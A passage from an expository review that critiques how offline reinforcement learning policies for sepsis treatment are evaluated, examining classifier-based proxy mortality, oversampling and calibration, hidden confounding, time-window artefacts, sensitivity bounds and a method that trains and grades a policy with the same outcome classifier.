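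The correction changes PosNegDM's 2.61% to 4.0% if all the classifier's errors were missed deaths, and to an impossible −1.1% if they were all false alarms. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below zero means the assumed error rates cannot have produced the observed share. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. Here that would give an estimate that no patient dies and hide the problem with the assumed error rates.

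The result is negative because the estimate is smaller than the classifier's error rate. PosNegDM's 2.61% corresponds to about 154 deaths, whereas the classifier made about 194 errors on a test set of the same size. Tamboli and colleagues repeated their experiment with five random seeds, got proxy mortalities between 1.89% and 2.61%, and concluded that the result is robust. That range does not reflect the classifier's bias, and the corrected estimates above differ by about five percentage points depending on which errors the classifier made.

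### Why the correction can fail on predicted states

The formula needs the error rates that apply to the patients being studied. Edwards and colleagues require these rates to be transportable from the validation data to the main study. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of epidemic surveillance, notes that the estimator is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics stay constant. A classifier validated on recorded states may have different error rates on states that another model generated.

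For the behavioural cloning baseline, the correction changes the proxy mortality from 56.5% to between 55% and 86%, depending on how the 194 errors divide between false positives and false negatives. That is still far above the clinicians' 9.6%. Using the error rates from the predicted states (a sensitivity of 46.7% and a specificity of 42.5%) would bring it back to 9.6%, but only because those rates assume that the policy's patients had the same outcomes as the recorded ones. If a policy treats patients differently, their outcomes are unknown, so the error rates can't be measured.

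Error rates can also shift because the policy changes which patients die. Schuler and colleagues describe two models with the same sensitivity, one of which recognises patients who are too ill to respond to treatment, while the other recognises patients whom treatment could save. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die under the clinicians' treatment. Sixty have advanced organ failure, and the classifier recognises 57 of them. The other 40 deteriorate suddenly, and it recognises 20 of them, so its overall sensitivity is 77%. Now suppose a new policy saves all 40 patients in the second group. Even with no false alarms, the classifier predicts 57 deaths, and dividing by the original sensitivity of 0.77 gives 74. The true number is 60, so the corrected estimate gives 26 lives saved instead of 40.

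### What counts as a death, and when

If Tamboli and colleagues trained their classifier on every state of a stay, they had to assign the label "death" even to states from the first hours of patients who died days later.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) show how late the warning signs of death can appear. They trained two neural networks on data from MIMIC-III sepsis patients to recognise states from which death is almost unavoidable, and raised a red flag when both networks' outputs crossed a strict threshold. The table shows the share of patients with a red flag at different times before their last recorded observation.

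| Hours before last observation | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% |

The flag is meant for nearly hopeless cases, so a less strict one would have picked out more patients at each point. The trend still shows that three days before the end, patients who will die can look much like those who will live. A classifier can at best give such states an intermediate risk, and converting that risk to a label will often produce an error. Training only on the last state avoids the mislabelled early hours, but the classifier then learns to recognise patients close to the end of their stay and may do poorly on states from the middle.

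Tamboli and colleagues describe their outcome as death during the stay in intensive care. Their cohort has 19,614 patients and 1,882 deaths. The cohort of Fatemi and colleagues has 19,611 patients and 1,881 deaths, but they count a death if it occurred within 48 hours of the last observation. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses the same 19,611 patients and the same 48-hour rule. The near-identical numbers suggest that PosNegDM's classifier may also have learned the 48-hour outcome. If so, a patient who left intensive care alive and died on an ordinary ward the next day would count as a death.

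Neither definition covers deaths weeks later. *Electronic Health Records* (2025), a study of MIMIC data, warns that hospital records can miss deaths after discharge to home care, which could bias a model if a hospital routinely sends severely ill patients home. Deaths after discharge are common among sepsis patients. *The impact of post-operative sepsis on mortality after hospital discharge* followed 1,857 patients who developed sepsis after planned surgery. Of those discharged, 4.6% died within 30 days, 8.1% within 90 days and 13.5% within a year, compared with 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.8% of similar surgical patients without sepsis.

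Some sepsis studies therefore use a longer window. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) counts deaths in hospital or within 90 days of discharge. In *Representation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Glycemic Control in Septic Patients* (2017), the 90-day death rate in a test set from MIMIC-III was about 31%. That is more than three times the 9.6% in PosNegDM's data, although the two studies also selected patients differently. A classifier trained on the short window counts a policy as successful even if it only postpones death until after the window ends.

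### Synthetic oversampling and calibration

Tamboli and colleagues used Borderline SMOTE to add synthetic deaths to their training set, which raises the death rate that the classifier learns. Survivors originally outnumbered deaths by 9.4 to 1. If a researcher duplicates deaths until the two groups are equal, the odds of death rise by a factor of 9.4 for every kind of patient, and a classifier that fits the new data well will overestimate them by the same factor.

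| True risk of death | 1% | 5% | 9.6% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk after balancing | 9% | 33% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

At a 50% threshold, this classifier predicts death for every patient with above-average risk. Tamboli and colleagues do not say how many synthetic deaths they added, so the distortion in their classifier may be smaller. If the training data included the early states of patients who died much later, Borderline SMOTE would also have created many synthetic deaths that resemble survivors.

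*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients, with and without balancing the classes. It balanced only the training data and tested on the original mix of patients. Balancing generally made calibration worse. No balancing method reliably improved discrimination, and SMOTE lowered AUROC by about 0.01.

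One of the ten datasets covers 110,204 Norwegian hospital admissions for sepsis and related conditions, in which 7.4% of patients died. The AUROC was 0.70 with or without SMOTE, but SMOTE raised the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, lower is better) from 0.067 to 0.225. Predicting the average death rate for everyone would score 0.069. With SMOTE, the model's predicted risks were therefore almost as inaccurate as predicting 50% for everyone, which would score 0.25.

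The damage was smaller in a dataset closer to PosNegDM's problem, where the task was to predict death within 48 hours in intensive care. Andersen and colleagues report the calibration intercept, which is 0 when the average predicted risk is right and negative when the model overestimates risk on average. SMOTE moved the intercept from −0.05 to −0.36, while randomly discarding survivors moved it to −3.16. The models for this dataset and the previous one used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. For a diabetes survey, Andersen and colleagues used a neural network, as Tamboli and colleagues did. With that model, SMOTE moved the intercept from −0.09 to −1.47 and lowered AUROC from 0.83 to 0.80.

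Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is less pessimistic. In tests of two tree-based methods on five public datasets, SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly, and its gains in discrimination typically outweighed this harm. Recalibrating the model's risks after training removed the harm. The simple formula that undoes a known change in the death rate would reverse the table above, but it did not work for SMOTE, because the synthetic patients also change the typical characteristics of patients who die in the training data.

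Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Of the 14 they found, nine reported worse calibration, four no harm and one mixed effects. They also cite simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the problem. Few researchers would notice it, since among 110 papers that applied such methods, 92 reported accuracy and only two assessed calibration.

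Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications oversample before splitting the data into training and test sets. Synthetic patients in the training set can then be blends of real patients in the test set, which inflates the test results. Tamboli and colleagues write that they upsampled the training set, so they appear to have avoided this mistake.

If the classifier overestimated risk, that would raise proxy mortality, as in the two baselines. Overestimation can't explain PosNegDM's very low figure, which comes from a next-state model that the same classifier helped to train.

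### What to report instead of accuracy

Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data, reporting calibration, and adjusting the decision threshold if the classifier misses too many deaths. Researchers who do resample should recalibrate the model and check it on independent data. Under TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers who correct for class imbalance should explain why and how, and report any recalibration.

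These recommendations apply to any clinical risk model. When a classifier's output becomes a policy's estimated death rate, a paper should also give:

- the number of deaths the classifier counts on the recorded states of held-out patients, using the same counting rule as for the policy, next to the number who died
- the same count on states predicted under the clinicians' treatments
- sensitivity and specificity per patient for both counts, and a death rate based on summed risks as well as one based on labels
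- the time window for deaths, and which states of a stay the classifier learned from
- the range of corrected death rates under plausible error rates, including any that fall below zero

Tamboli and colleagues could produce the first two counts from their existing data and models. If the count on predicted states were near 56%, as it was for behavioural cloning, they would know that 2.61% cannot be taken as a death rate.

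## Bias from learning on past treatment decisions

A classifier can pass every check on past patients and still give wrong predictions under a new policy because, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, its predictions assume that clinicians will keep making the same decisions. Using more data or a more flexible algorithm does not solve this problem, because it only models the same past decisions more precisely.

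### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when clinicians base treatment on such a model. It uses the radiotherapy example described earlier, in which a hospital withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, even though they benefit from it most. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers for 100 patients in each group.

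| Who receives radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | Overall survival | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 40% | 0.71 |

The model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones, which exactly matches past patients' survival. Under the new rule, 20 more patients die, yet the AUROC rises because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model was working better.

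Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if it makes outcomes worse for a group of patients, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after clinicians start using it. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. In their simulations, such models arose without extreme treatment effects, and AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The conditions for harm do not include the model's accuracy on past patients, so a high score does not rule out harm.

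AUROC can fall because a model has improved care. If a hospital that treated no one starts treating the patients at highest predicted risk, and the treatment works, many of them will survive despite the model's prediction. Calibration is also hard to interpret, because a calibration check can fail whether outcomes get worse or better. In the example, the model predicted 40% survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. The new rule lowers their survival to 20%, so the check would fail, but it would also fail if the rule had raised their survival to 60%. A model that stays well calibrated after clinicians start to use it has changed no outcomes, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless for decisions.

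An outcome classifier used to evaluate a learned policy has the same limitation, even though no clinician acts on its predictions. If it predicts survival from tumour growth alone, it estimates 40 survivors among the patients with fast-growing tumours whether or not the policy gives them radiotherapy.

### A worked example with hidden severity

In intensive care, clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, so the records mix the effect of treatment with the effect of illness. Another example with invented numbers shows how far this can mislead a classifier. A hospital has 10,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill, and its records do not include severity. Clinicians treat 10% of the mild patients and 90% of the severe ones.

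| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Mild, untreated | 4,500 | 225 | 5% |
| Severe, treated | 4,500 | 1,800 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 500 | 250 | 50% |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but the classifier can only distinguish treated from untreated patients. Of the 5,000 treated patients, 1,820 died, so it predicts a 36.4% risk of death with treatment. Of the 5,000 untreated patients, 475 died, so it predicts a 9.5% risk without treatment. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, and data from another 10,000 patients at the same hospital would confirm them.

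| Policy | Classifier's estimate of the death rate | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| Clinicians' decisions | 22.95% | 22.95% |
| Treat everyone | 36.4% | 22.0% |

The classifier predicts that treating no one would prevent 1,345 deaths, but doing so would actually cause 455 additional deaths. The classifier's estimate of deaths under the clinicians' own decisions is exactly right, so comparing predicted with observed deaths under current care would not reveal the error.

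Reweighting gives the same wrong answer. Without data on severity, clinicians appear to treat every patient with a probability of 50%, so each treated patient has a weight of 2. The estimate for treating everyone is 2 × 1,820 = 3,640 deaths, or 36.4%. Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation would not help either, because they also lack data on severity.

If the records included severity, the classifier would learn all four death rates, and averaging over the two groups would give the correct 22% for treating everyone and 27.5% for treating no one. An imperfect severity score that put 80% of the patients in each group into the right category would help much less. Adjusting for it would change the estimates to 12.5% for treating no one and 34.0% for treating everyone. These are slightly closer to the truth, but the harmful policy of treating no one still appears far better.

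In a method such as PosNegDM, the bias can enter through either the outcome classifier or the next-state model. If the classifier's inputs include the drugs and fluids the patient received, it learns to treat high doses as a sign of approaching death. The next-state model may learn that patients on vasopressors tend to have worse measurements four hours later. It then predicts a dangerous state after a vasopressor, and the classifier predicts death from that state.

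### Learned policies that undertreat the sickest

Gottesman and colleagues use the same pattern to explain why the policies they learned from sepsis records recommended almost no treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. No comparable patients had gone untreated, so the algorithm favored withholding treatment, which had no recorded deaths.

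Allowing too few treatments produced the opposite error. The researchers also let an algorithm decide only when to intubate patients (connect them to a ventilator through a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and could recommend no other treatment. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

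Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, traced the bias against aggressive treatment to how researchers group patients. They used 21,189 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and modeled them with 200 patient states and 30 possible treatments. If a state contains both healthier and sicker patients, the healthier ones receive less treatment and survive more often. An algorithm that cannot separate them recommends the lower dose for everyone in that state.

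Liu and colleagues designed the states to reduce this bias, but their estimates show how large it can still be. They evaluated a policy that never gives vasopressors and always gives the lowest level of fluids, at most 100 mL in four hours. Its estimated value was not significantly different from the clinicians'. Taken literally, this means that withholding nearly all fluids and vasopressors from patients with sepsis would not increase deaths. The learned policy scored higher than both, and 69.9% of the clinicians' decisions were estimated to be worse than its choices with 99% confidence. They calculated that confidence by retraining on resampled patients, which they acknowledge cannot detect biases in the dataset.

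They also explain why such a comparison can underrate clinicians. The estimate of the clinicians' policy assumes that, in each state, clinicians choose at random, with fixed probabilities, among the recorded treatments. In the worked example, treating a random half of the patients would give a death rate of 24.75%. The clinicians also treated half, but their patients' death rate was 22.95% because they mostly treated the severe patients, who benefit more.

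### Decisions to end life support

Some patients stop receiving vasopressors because they, their families and their doctors have decided to end life-prolonging treatment. A review cited by Ren and Liao in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* found that, among patients who died in intensive care, the share who had such treatment withdrawn ranged from 0% to 84%. The MIMIC-III data they used do not label these decisions, so a falling dose before death looks like any other treatment decision. Ren and Liao call it toxic mimicry when a model copies such patterns as if they were good treatment.

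They trained two models on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The Medical Decision Transformer learns to reproduce clinicians' doses and takes the patient's earlier treatments as input. HCT-RL, their own design, leaves out earlier treatments and adds a value model that penalises unfamiliar doses. The Medical Decision Transformer did better on the usual measures. Its mean squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value from fitted Q evaluation was 65.29, compared with 63.43.

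Ren and Liao then changed the test patients' measurements and observed how the recommendations changed. The central test used lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Sepsis guidelines recommend guiding treatment by lactate, so a higher level should not lead to less treatment. They set each patient's lactate to 15 different levels, from two standard deviations below the mean to five above, and kept the other measurements as recorded.

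As lactate increased, HCT-RL's average treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in all. The Medical Decision Transformer's average treatment fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels and partly recovered at the extremes. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was +1.00 for HCT-RL and −0.67 for the Medical Decision Transformer.

Two further tests gave similar results:

- When blood pressure fell while heart rate and lactate rose, HCT-RL increased vasopressors more steeply than when blood pressure fell alone. The Medical Decision Transformer responded almost identically in both cases. On MIMIC-IV patients, without retraining, it recommended lower doses for the sicker combination.
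- When the researchers added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function that should have little bearing on the immediate dose, the Medical Decision Transformer's recommendations changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's on MIMIC-III (0.060 against 0.032). On MIMIC-IV the figures were 0.062 and 0.003.

These tests are good evidence that a model can score well and still recommend treatment that conflicts with guidelines, but weaker evidence about the cause. Ren and Liao had no labels for comfort care, so they could only infer that the Medical Decision Transformer had copied end-of-life decisions. The two models also differ in their inputs and training, so comparing them cannot isolate one cause. The lactate test measured fluids and vasopressors together, so the fall may not have come from vasopressors, although Ren and Liao describe it that way in the abstract. A patient with extreme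 lactate and otherwise unchanged measurements may also be unlike anyone in the training data. Ren and Liao describe the tests as a safety screen and acknowledge that passing them does not show that a policy improves outcomes.

Other algorithms that lacked the same information have shown the opposite pattern. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) compared its algorithms' vasopressor recommendations with clinicians' decisions for patients who later died. The algorithms recommended vasopressors more and more consistently as death approached. Clinicians gave them about 40% of the time on average, but this share fell rapidly in the last ten hours. The researchers note that the difference does not mean clinicians were acting wrongly, because the data did not include families'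 decisions to stop treatment.

Unrecorded decisions to move dying patients to comfort care can make a drug look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 patients are close to death and 10 of them would recover whether or not they received vasopressors. Clinicians stop the drug for 50 patients who have no chance of recovery, and all 50 die. Of the 50 who stay on it, 40 die. The records show a death rate of 100% without the drug and 80% with it, and a classifier may attribute the whole difference to the drug. Hidden severity of illness has the opposite effect and makes treatment look harmful. Both biases are probably present in sepsis records, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

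### Treatments that comparable patients rarely received

The estimate also depends on guesswork when a policy recommends a treatment that similar patients hardly ever received. If the records in the worked example included severity but clinicians treated every severe patient, the death rate for treating everyone would still be easy to estimate. For treating no one, the records would give a death rate of 5% among mild patients, but they would contain no untreated severe patients. Depending on how many severe patients would die without treatment, the overall death rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%.

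A classifier will still produce a single number, which depends on its design:

- A model that separates patients by treatment first, and finds only mild patients among the untreated, predicts a death rate of 5% for treating no one.
- A model that assumes the treatment lowers every patient's risk by the same number of percentage points predicts 23%.
- A model that assumes the treatment changes every patient's odds of death by the same factor, as a simple logistic regression does, predicts 25.4%.

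The true figure is 27.5%. All three models fit the records equally well, so testing on held-out patients cannot distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues state that their method cannot evaluate treatments it has not observed. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* proposes reporting intervals for such treatments.

Nanayakkara and colleagues trained several copies of their model on resampled patients and used the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty. The disagreement grew as patients deteriorated, because the training data contain fewer examples of patients in worse condition. Large disagreement is a reason to distrust an estimate, but the copies can also agree on a biased one because they all learn from the same past decisions.

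### The order of events within a time window

Dividing a stay into four-hour windows can also make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal from 8:00 to 12:00 and collapses at 13:00. A clinician starts a vasopressor at 13:10, and the pressure recovers by 14:00.

If the treatment were paired with measurements from the same window, 12:00 to 16:00, the state before treatment would include the recovery. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this misalignment. Sun and Tang avoid it by using the previous window, but then the state before treatment is normal and the collapse appears in the following window, so the vasopressor appears to come before the fall in pressure.

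Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often dividing records into time windows reverses the apparent order of a glucose reading and the dose change that followed it. Among MIMIC-IV patients on continuous insulin infusions, this happened in more than 70% of all such pairs, and wider windows made it worse. Averaging within windows also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose. Of 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had trained on data resampled in a similar way.

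They then tested the consequences in a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients. A policy standing in for a competent clinician adjusted insulin at irregular times, and three algorithms learned from its records. Policies trained on the original records did best. Those trained on four-hour windows did up to 60% worse, and all of these did worse than the policy that had produced the data. Fitted Q evaluation did not reveal this, because on the resampled data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions on the unprocessed data were reasonably accurate.

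The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's simple measurements may exaggerate the harm. Still, the result is a reason for caution in sepsis research, where four-hour windows are standard.

Sun and Tang used off-policy evaluation to compare step lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours for sepsis treatment. They trained policies on MIMIC-III data with each step length and evaluated each policy on test data with all four. The training algorithm used a fixed estimate of the clinicians' policy, based on similar patients. Sun and Tang measured value as the percentage of patients who survive, so the table converts their weighted importance sampling estimates into death rates. The clinicians' death rate was 5.9%.

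| Step length in the test data | Policy trained on 1-hour steps | 2-hour steps | 4-hour steps | 8-hour steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.2% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 2 hours | 6.5% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| 4 hours | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 8 hours | 5.9% | 5.9% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Training on the usual four-hour steps gives an estimated mortality of 2.4% with one test set and 8.7% with another. Depending on the test set, the policy appears to prevent more than half of all deaths or to cause many additional ones. Part of this spread is noise, since the 2.4% estimate has an effective sample size of only 26 and an interval from 0.6% to 6.0%, and Sun and Tang selected a separate policy for each result. When they replaced the fixed estimate of the clinicians' policy with a neural network, the pattern changed again, and more of the results fell below the clinicians' mortality. They conclude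 that one-hour and two-hour steps with the fixed estimate were the best and most stable combination overall, and that step length is a central design choice.

### Merging different patients into one state

The way researchers summarise a patient's condition matters as much as the length of a time step. When Gottesman and colleagues changed only the random starting point of their clustering, the learned recommendations matched the original ones just 26% of the time. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give about 4% agreement, so the algorithm had learned something from the data. But most of its recommendations changed with the starting point, so any estimated death rate applied to only one of the many policies it could have produced.

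Merging patients can also bring back the problem of hidden severity, even when the original records include severity. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove exactly when this happens for a single decision. For each patient and treatment, they divide the probability that the new policy gives the treatment by the probability that clinicians gave it. Merging patients is safe if, for each treatment, they all have the same ratio. If their ratios differ, the merged data can fit several values for the policy, and data from more patients would not determine which is right.

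In the worked example, the ratio for treating everyone is 1/0.1 = 10 for mild patients and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for severe ones. A clustering algorithm that put both groups into one state would lose this distinction. Even a researcher who knew both treatment rates could then conclude only that the death rate for treating everyone lies between 20.2% and 64.7%. With a different mix of mild and severe patients, the range could be as wide as 80 percentage points. If clinicians had treated both groups equally often, the simple average of the treated patients' outcomes would be correct even after the merger.

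### Better records and more modest policies

The most direct remedy is to record what clinicians know. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend diagramming which factors influence which others, then checking whether the data include every common cause of treatment and outcome. For sepsis, the data need at least a label for decisions to limit treatment and better measures of severity.

Better use of existing measurements also helps. Before grouping patients, Liu and colleagues weighted the measurements so that they correlated as strongly as possible with treatment, severity and outcome. The state also included the fluids and vasopressors given over the previous 12 hours, because a patient with normal blood pressure on a high vasopressor dose is in a very different condition from one who needs no drugs. The weighting made the states more uniform, and in those with the most septic shock, patients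 with and without shock had received much more similar vasopressor doses than without it.

This comparison is a useful check for any study. If two recognisable groups share a state but receive different treatment, clinicians are using information that the state leaves out. The comparison cannot detect factors that the records omit, and Liu and colleagues found that some mixing remained.

Data from randomised trials avoid this bias because chance decides who receives each treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe how to evaluate a policy with an ordinary trial by averaging the outcomes of patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched the policy's advice. But such trials usually compare only a few treatments, while a sepsis policy chooses among 25 every few hours.

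Another remedy is to evaluate only policies that stay close to current practice. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that clinicians used often enough to evaluate. They argue that past records cannot contain an excellent strategy that no clinician tried, but can help identify the best of the decisions clinicians made. Sun and Tang's algorithm applies a version of this advice by excluding any treatment that similar patients received too rarely.

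Excluding rare treatments reduces extrapolation but does not remove confounding. In the worked example, clinicians appear to treat half of all patients, so neither treating nor withholding treatment looks rare, and the exclusion would still allow a policy of treating no one. Limiting the policy to small changes from clinicians' practice offers better protection. For a single decision, a policy that differs from clinicians' choices for only 500 of 10,000 patients can change the death rate by at most five percentage points, however strong the hidden confounding.

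*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to calculate a range for the difference in performance between two policies directly. A common approach instead estimates a range for each policy and subtracts one from the other, which counts uncertainty about patients whom both policies would treat alike. Much of this shared uncertainty cancels when the difference is calculated directly, so the comparison can be conclusive when the separate ranges would leave it open.

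### Bounding the effect of hidden confounders

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a confounder missing from the records would have to be to overturn a conclusion. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that a hidden confounder can change the odds that a patient receives a treatment by at most a factor of Λ (lambda). A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, while a value of 2 means that a patient's true odds may be anywhere between half and twice the odds estimated from the records.

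The method works as follows in the worked example:

1. The records suggest that every patient has a 50% chance of treatment, or odds of 1.
2. With Λ = 2, the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2, so the true probability lies between one third and two thirds.
3. A patient's weight is 1 divided by this probability. Instead of being exactly 2, it can be anything from 1.5 to 3.
4. The researcher chooses the weights within these limits that give the lowest possible death rate, and then those that give the highest. In both cases the weights must add up to 10,000 patients.

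The lowest death rate for treating everyone is 27.3%, or 2,730 deaths, which comes from giving each of the 1,820 deaths the minimum weight of 1.5. The highest is 52.3%, or 5,230 deaths, which comes from giving each of the 3,180 survivors the minimum weight instead.

| Limit Λ | Treat no one | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 7.1% to 14.3% | 27.3% to 52.3% |
| 4 | 5.9% to 23.8% | 22.8% to 60.3% |
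| 9 | 5.3% to 47.5% | 20.2% to 64.7% |

The two ranges stay apart until the limit Λ reaches about 3.8, so a researcher who thought a limit of 3 was generous would wrongly conclude that treating no one is safer. Clinicians in the example treat severe patients with odds of 9, so the correct limit is 9, and the ranges contain the true death rates only once the limit reaches about 4.8. The example shows that a narrow range is reassuring only if the chosen limit is large enough. This qualifies the advice in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to trust an estimate when its range is narrow and to collect more data on the hidden factor when it is wide.

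The right limit on a hidden factor's influence can't be determined from the records, but a plausible one can be estimated from them. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) tests this in a simple sepsis simulator, hiding from the algorithm whether each patient has diabetes. It uses the largest influence of any recorded vital sign in place of that of diabetes, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. The estimated values were conservative, but the policies were close to those found with the true influence of diabetes. In real patients, a hidden factor such as a decision to end treatment could have more influence than any vital sign.

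Repeated decisions make the ranges much wider. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* extends the analysis to sequences of decisions, using a related limit, Γ (gamma), on how much a hidden factor can change the odds of treatment at each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises applications of this method, including sepsis in intensive care. Comparisons between policies remained informative with Γ above 5 when a hidden factor could affect only one decision, but stopped being informative at a Γ of about 1.5 when it could affect every decision.

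Errors in the estimated treatment probabilities can multiply over a stay. For an uncommon treatment, if the odds are off by a factor of 1.5, the probability is off by nearly as much. Over a 13-step stay, an error of 1.5 at every step could change a patient's weight in the survival estimate by a factor of about 195. How ill a patient looks to an experienced nurse or doctor can influence every dose, and that influence would not have to be very strong to cause errors this large.

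## Training and grading a policy with the same classifier

Hidden confounding can bias any estimate based on past records. PosNegDM adds an avoidable problem by using the same classifier to train the policy and to grade it.

### The survival loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to make a number, the *loss*, as small as possible. DualSight, the network that predicts the next treatment and the next state, minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

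L_total = α × L_action + β × L_state + γ × L_survival.

The action loss covers the choice of treatment, and the state loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and recorded next states. The survival loss is

L_survival = E[log(1 − MC(DualSight(τ)))].

Here τ is a recorded trajectory, and DualSight(τ) is the patient state the network predicts from it. MC is the probability of survival that the frozen classifier gives for that state, and E is the average over the training trajectories. The loss falls as this probability rises, so the network learns to predict states that the classifier labels as survival. The headline results use α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 1.

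Tamboli and colleagues apply this loss to every patient, including the 1,319 in the training set who died. For a dying patient, the state loss is lower for a prediction of the recorded deterioration, while the survival loss is lower for a prediction of recovery. Their published algorithm uses a standard variant of the survival loss, −log(MC). Suppose the classifier gives a 10% chance of survival to a patient's true next state and 90% to a prediction that misses every measurement by half a standard deviation. The inaccurate prediction then lowers the survival loss from 2.30 to 0.11 and adds 0.25 to the state loss, or only 0.025 after weighting, so training strongly favours it.

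DualSight outputs the next state and the next treatment together, so it can lower the survival loss by predicting healthier states without changing the treatments it recommends. The survival loss can affect those recommendations only indirectly, through the network layers that both outputs share.

### Removing one loss at a time

Tamboli and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that weaken or remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. The table shows six of their settings, with agreement defined as in the headline results.

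| Setting | Agreement | Proxy mortality, step by step | Proxy mortality, complete trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses, headline weights | 94.6% | 2.61% | 0.18% |
| No survival loss (γ = 0) | 94.7% | 60.41% | 10.29% |
| Weak survival loss (γ = 0.1) | 94.3% | 5.21% | 0.49% |
| No action loss (α = 0) | 4.6% | 6.12% | 0.36% |
| Weaker action loss (α = 0.3) | 94.0% | 6.07% | 0.63% |
| Stronger state loss (β = 1) | 92.8% | 10.02% | 0.67% |

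Without the survival loss, step-by-step proxy mortality rises from 2.61% to 60.41%, while agreement with clinicians changes by only 0.1 percentage points. Tamboli and colleagues conclude that the loss is important for reducing mortality. But as with behavioural cloning, differences in treatment can't explain the 60.41%. The policy departs from the clinicians at 5.3% of steps, which can affect at most 53% of survivors, and the method counts at least 56% of survivors as dead.

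Without the survival loss, DualSight scores 60.41%, between the two baselines' 56.5% and 66.6%. PosNegDM's advantage over the baselines therefore depends on that loss.

Over complete trajectories, the version without the survival loss has a proxy mortality of 10.29%, close to the 9.6% of patients who died. The match could be a coincidence, since the same network and classifier give 60.41% when deaths are counted step by step.

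The version without the action loss is the clearest test of whether the score depends on treatment. This network is never trained to recommend particular treatments, and it matches the clinicians 4.6% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 25 treatments. Patients treated almost at random should do much worse than those treated by clinicians. Yet the method estimates a death rate of 6.12% step by step, below the clinicians' 9.6%. Over complete trajectories, where the network's recommendations feed back into its later predictions, the estimate is 0.36%, or about 21 of 5,884 patients.

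Adding an action loss with a weight of 0.3 raises agreement from 4.6% to 94%, but step-by-step mortality hardly changes (6.12% to 6.07%), and complete-trajectory mortality rises. Increasing the weight from 0.3 to 1 more than halves step-by-step mortality, although agreement rises by only 0.6 points. If the score measured the quality of treatment, the first change should have affected it far more than the second.

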